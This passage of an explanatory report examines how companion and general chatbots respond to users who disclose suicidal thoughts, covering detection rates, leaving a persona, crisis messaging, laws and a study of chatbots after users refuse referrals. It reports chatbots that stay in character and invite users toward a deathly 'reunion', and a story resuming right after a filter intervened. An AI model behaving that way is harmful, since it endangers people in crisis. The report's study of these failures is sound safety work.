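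More of a user's history would help a detector. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, explains that earlier attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors of suicide, and that most AI systems don't have access to this information. It adds that people can move toward a crisis and back within a single conversation. A detector therefore has to keep checking the newest message, the conversation around it and earlier disclosures in the account. Deng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their two-week study, in which risky content appeared at less predictable times among the more distressed users.

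### What a flag is worth

Because crises are rare, even a good classifier is wrong most of the time when it raises a flag. Suppose a service has a million conversations, 1,500 of them with a user at risk. Its classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350 correct flags

998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985 false flags

1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

About one interruption in eight reaches somebody at risk, and the classifier still misses 150 people.

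The 1,500 matches a rate in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The share of conversations with such signs is probably lower, because many users have several conversations a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs. If a classifier judged a million single messages with the same accuracy, only about 4% of its flags would be right. Long conversations also raise the chance of an error. If each message from a safe user has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a user who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of at least one.

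Companion apps may see more disclosures. At a disclosure rate of 0.4%, roughly the share of exchanges that touched on self-harm in Deng's study, 27% of flags would be correct.

The company could make the classifier stricter. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of safe conversations but caught 60% of the dangerous ones, nearly half its flags would be right, but it would miss 600 people instead of 150. No single threshold suits every response, so stronger responses need stricter thresholds. At the current setting, with about 7.4 false flags for each correct one, an action does more good than harm only if it helps a person at risk more than 7.4 times as much as it harms a safe user. Asking whether the user is thinking about suicide easily meets that condition. Locking the account probably doesn't, and sending the police almost certainly doesn't.

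The user's answer can also serve as a second test. Suppose the chatbot asks all 11,335 flagged users, and a second model then reads their answers alongside earlier conversations. If the second model confirms the flags for 90% of the people at risk and 5% of the others, 1,215 correct flags and about 499 false ones remain, so 71% of the remaining flags are correct. The service can then reserve a full exit from the story for this smaller group. The 135 people at risk whom the second model wrongly cleared would still have been asked the question. In practice, the two models would tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

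A company that skips this grading may end up showing everyone the same small banner, including a user who has just named a time.

### Leaving the persona

Jonathan Gavalas received referrals in the same chat window as declarations of love, and the romance resumed each time. To prevent this, a service has to change the text the model is continuing, because the persona exists in that text. It can replace the persona in the system prompt with crisis instructions, and give the model a plain summary of what the user has disclosed instead of hours of romantic conversation. It can also write the opening words of the reply, since the rest of the reply has to fit them. It can show the message under its own name, without the character's name and picture. These changes have to last until the service ends them, because if they last for only one reply, the persona will return in the next.

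A service can also hand the conversation to a different model, as Chai does for messages it flags as self-harm. OpenAI began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Limiting persona drift inside the model, as Lu's team did, needs no detector and could be combined with either method.

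Breaking character abruptly can distress users. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found distress among attached users when a companion's reply departed from what they expected. One participant complained that the chatbot asked for their name just after they had confided that their wife was cheating. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University studied Replika users. Laestadius told Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real*, that some users described feeling suicidal after their companion behaved very differently from usual.

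Those users were reacting to erratic behavior, and a planned safety message need not resemble it. But users can't tell the difference unless the service explains it. The message should make clear who is now speaking, why the story has stopped and whether the character will return. A service could also explain at sign-up that it will step outside the story if someone's life seems to be in danger, so the interruption isn't a surprise.

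### What to say

Replying only "I am an AI" is a poor response to someone who has just disclosed a wish to die. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025), the clinician Whiteside recommended that a chatbot first assess how urgent the situation is. For a person in acute crisis, she suggested helping them through the next ten minutes, offering to connect them with 988, and sharing ways to lower stress during the call.

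Suppose a user tells a character that they will soon be "home". The service could explain that it has paused the story out of concern for the user, and ask plainly whether coming home means suicide. It could add that the character is a program, that nobody is waiting in another place, and that dying would not bring them together. It should then let the user answer. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a model's reply to a distressed user was good, so no wording will satisfy every expert.

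### The case against reminders

In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that regular reminders that a chatbot isn't human may not help users who seek out a companion, and may harm some of them.

These interventions assume that users in immersive role-play already know they are talking to an AI, and there is good evidence that they do. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found that teenagers felt guilt, grief or distress even when they knew a companion was artificial. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with conversations about policy in which 98% of the participants who saw no label still knew they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of them remembered a label that had never appeared.

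Knowing that a chatbot is artificial may also deepen a user's attachment to it. People confide in chatbots partly because chatbots can't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to strengthen emotional ties. Others feel sad that the one companion who supports them is artificial. Taenyun Kim, a doctoral student who studies chatbots, said in The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026) that a reminder that the chatbot isn't human would make him feel lonelier.

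Their most serious warning concerns users who imagine death as a way to reach the character. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Campos-Castillo said that if a reminder conveys that the companion can't be reached "in this reality", a user may think of leaving this reality to join it. She pointed to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed that wish. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), she also cites two teenagers who died and who had both repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks. The phrase comes from an online community whose members try to move to alternate realities, sometimes using chatbots. She adds that nobody knows whether interest in shifting led to risky chatbot use or whether earlier distress led to both.

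Other clinicians and commentators want more reminders. Whiteside wants a chatbot to repeat "I'm a machine" every time, an essay in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders in emotionally sensitive conversations, and the American Psychological Association has encouraged developers to include them. All three positions predate the paper, so none is a response to it.

The two researchers don't oppose every disclosure. Laestadius told Kokal that a chatbot should never lie about being an AI, and both want research on when to send reminders. A reminder sent every three hours may well interrupt a lonely user at the worst moment to tell them something they already know. A crisis message, by contrast, is sent for a reason and can include a question.

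She also pointed out that people can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is a little sentient. For a user in crisis, the dangerous idea is that the character exists somewhere and that death leads there, so the message has to deny that directly. Nobody has tested whether the denial would protect such a user or cause them intense grief. In the published cases, though, the character stayed in role and invited the user to come, which is hard to defend as the safer reply. The researchers' evidence consists of interviews, surveys and a few deaths, with no experiment on reminders. Laestadius says that only the companies hold the data that could answer the question.

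### Handing over to another person

A referral often just gives the user a phone number and ends the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz contrast this with a warm handoff, in which a clinician personally connects someone to the next source of care. Research on adolescents with depression and anxiety found that warm handoffs work better than electronic referrals. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that connected at-risk users directly to a person.

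A chatbot could get closer to a warm handoff than most do by offering to start the call, helping the user write a text to a sister, and staying in the conversation while they wait for an answer. *Recommendations for Mental Health Chatbot Conversations*, a review of research, suggests that users name a trusted person in advance for emergencies, which spares them from having to think of someone during a crisis. OpenAI has announced plans for such contacts.

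Some people will still refuse to call a crisis line. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some fear the police or involuntary hospitalization. Others distrust institutions or can't afford care. A chatbot that repeats the number without asking what is stopping them won't help.

### When the user declines help

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (September 2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 general chatbots from eight companies. Each opened with a simulated user disclosing suicidal thoughts at one of three levels, from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. If the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, and kept declining for as long as the chatbot's replies included a referral, up to ten times. The user then asked to talk about something else and chatted about medieval history.

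Every conversation included a referral, nearly always in the first reply. After the first refusal, the chatbots differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 received an average of 0.01 refusals before it gave a reply without a referral, and Gemini 3.7 Flash received 9.94.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Replies asking about safety while the user refused | Replies asking what stood in the way of help | Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject |
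|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 54.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% |

A low persistence score can hide quite different behavior, because the count stopped at the first reply without a referral. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral at once but always asked about safety and usually returned to the referral later. DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never returned to it. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral every time and hardly ever asked how the user was.

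Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was keeping the user from it. Gatekeeper training, which prepares laypeople to help someone at risk, treats that question as central to persuasion. The chatbots that gave up soonest also tended to present themselves as the user's support (a correlation of −0.80). Several of the 17 chatbots come from the same companies, so they provide fewer than 17 independent comparisons.

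Users who disclosed an intention to act received only 1.26 more refusals than those with a passive wish to die. In all five pairs where the researchers could compare versions, the newer one stopped refusing sooner, and persistence in the two OpenAI lines fell by about half. The study can't show why. Nobody has established how often a chatbot should repeat itself, and ten identical referrals may well drive a person away.

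The script was the same whatever the chatbot wrote, and the models had no persona or system prompt. On a companion app, the character is already the user's main support, so the user's refusal to call may end the subject even faster. A better reply to "I'd rather talk to you" would accept the refusal, ask what makes calling hard, and offer something smaller, such as a text message or a friend's company for the evening. It would return to the question later.

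### Whether the story resumes

No study compares ways of resuming a role-play after a crisis, so designers have to rely on individual cases. In the Singapore test, a story resumed one turn after the filter had stopped it. If a user has described a plan, the service should keep the role-play paused at least until another person is involved, and probably longer. If a user mentioned a passing thought and then talked it through, an hour may be enough.

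When the character returns, the plot that led to death should not resume. If the app has long-term memory, the service should delete the promised reunion from the stored facts about the relationship, or the software may retrieve it in a later conversation. The service should also keep its own record of the disclosure and check in with the user under its own name.

Never resuming the role-play can also harm users. A user who permanently loses a companion after admitting to suicidal thoughts learns not to admit them again, and users' grief after Replika's 2023 change suggests how hard that loss can be.

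### How the designs compare

| Design | Strength | Weakness | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice over the chat | Reliable number in the company's voice | User can dismiss it while the scene goes on | No published count of resulting calls |
| Switch to another model | Removes the model that was playing the lover | New model may pick up the old tone from the conversation | OpenAI reports better replies overall, but not the switch's share |
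| Concern in character, with a referral | Draws on the user's trust | Advice arrives as part of the fiction | Scattered user accounts |
| Full exit from the persona | Ends the contradictory signals | Can feel like abandonment | None from real crises |
| Locked session | Stops harmful replies at once | Leaves the user alone | None, and clinical advice leans against it |
| Human review | Better judgment of unclear cases | Slow, costly and intrusive | None published |
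| Alert to parents | Brings in someone nearby | Home may be unsafe, and teenagers may stop confiding | None published |
| No open-ended chat for minors | Prevents failures with the minors it identifies | Misses false ages and ends harmless play | No published effect on safety |

Most of the last column is empty. Companies have published how often models write acceptable replies, which doesn't show how many users reached another person. The closest evidence on notices comes from search engines. Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people who see a crisis line there call it.

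Concern voiced in character is the hardest intervention to judge. A character the user loves may persuade them to phone a friend when a stranger's message wouldn't, and staying in character avoids the shock that worries Laestadius. One of the teenagers on Character.AI's Discord server described a character doing something like this. But Gavalas also got referrals in the persona's voice, and they changed nothing. It therefore seems best to use in-character concern for early sadness and to drop the character fully once the user mentions a wish to die. A service could combine the two approaches by letting the character end the scene in a sentence and hand over to the service.

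Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation in a crisis may itself be harmful. In their summary of policies from February 2026, Google's rules for Gemini are among the strictest: when a prompt very probably concerns self-harm, Gemini redirects the user to crisis resources and the conversation ends. Locking the conversation stops a model that is encouraging suicide. It makes sense when the service can't trust any of its models to reply, though that's a reason to fix the models.

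The number of flags soon limits human review. At five minutes each, the 11,335 flags from a million conversations would take about 945 hours. Character.AI told eSafety that it had 16 moderators, including contractors. They would need more than seven full working days to review those flags, but only a little over one day for the 1,714 cases left after a second check. Alerts to parents need at least that level of accuracy, because a false alarm reveals a teenager's private writing to their family. Saltz and Leibowicz also quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. Even a correct alert therefore seldom reaches a family in the last hours before a death, and it should prompt a conversation rather than panic.

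Character.AI reduced minors' daily limits over a few weeks before ending their open-ended chat, a gentler way to withdraw a companion than Replika's overnight change. It added age checks in Australia in early 2026. The company hasn't published what happened to the users who left, some of whom may have moved to apps with weaker protections.

### What the model developers require

OpenAI's Model Spec rules out immersive role-play about self-harm for teenagers. For adults, its rule against enabling self-harm still applies when the model plays a companion persona. In the October 2025 update, OpenAI also asked models to pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk and to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs linked to distress. The guidance on indirect signs comes closest to covering euphemism explicitly.

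Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should point users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the business using Claude instructs. It should also never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. During role-play, applying that rule requires the model to judge whether the question comes from the person or their character. Users may ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help with personal struggles, but only if there are no signs of risk. Claude models tend to drop the referral after one refusal, which is hard to reconcile with that condition.

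Both documents describe what a developer wants, and the declined-help study shows how much models can differ in practice. The documents also don't bind companies that run other models, and most of the companion services in eSafety's report rely at least partly on other models.

### What the laws require

New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Their crisis rules are similar, but they differ on reminders that the companion isn't human. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours for all users, and it must say that the companion can't feel human emotion. California requires reminders every three hours only for users the company knows are minors.

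| Rule | What it demands in a crisis | Does it cover euphemism? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses, and a referral | Not by name, though "reasonable efforts" leaves room for it |
| California SB 243 | A published protocol against suicide content, and a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts | Not by name, so it depends on what counts as expressing them |
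| Australia's codes | Crisis information, age checks for the riskiest features, and regular testing | Partly, because the definition of self-harm material turns on whether it encourages suicide |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | A supportive, safety-oriented reply | Yes, through indirect signs of risk |
| Anthropic's constitution | Emergency or basic safety information when life is at risk | Not by name, so the model must judge |

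Neither state law requires the chatbot to leave its persona, so a company could apparently comply by showing a banner while the character continues the scene. Nepal and colleagues point out that the laws also don't specify what a chatbot should do when the user refuses the referral.

The Australian definition covers more of what a chatbot might say. It includes material that encourages or promotes suicide and does not rely on a list of words, so a character's invitation to "arrive" could fall within it. It does not necessarily cover a chatbot's failure to recognize a user's hint, because the chatbot can miss the hint without producing such material.

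*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), counts almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026, with laws passed in 16 by the end of July. Most address dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, and ten have specific provisions for minors. Michigan legislators have proposed keeping minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably undermine their safety.

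JCOTS advises lawmakers to regulate design features rather than content, and to stop treating companions as a separate category from general chatbots that people use for company. Ending that separation would cover a persona that develops within an ordinary assistant, as Gavalas's did. A design law could also require a chatbot to drop its persona in a crisis. This would be easier to check than a duty to recognize hints, because an inspector can read the system prompt and test whether the character returns on the next turn.
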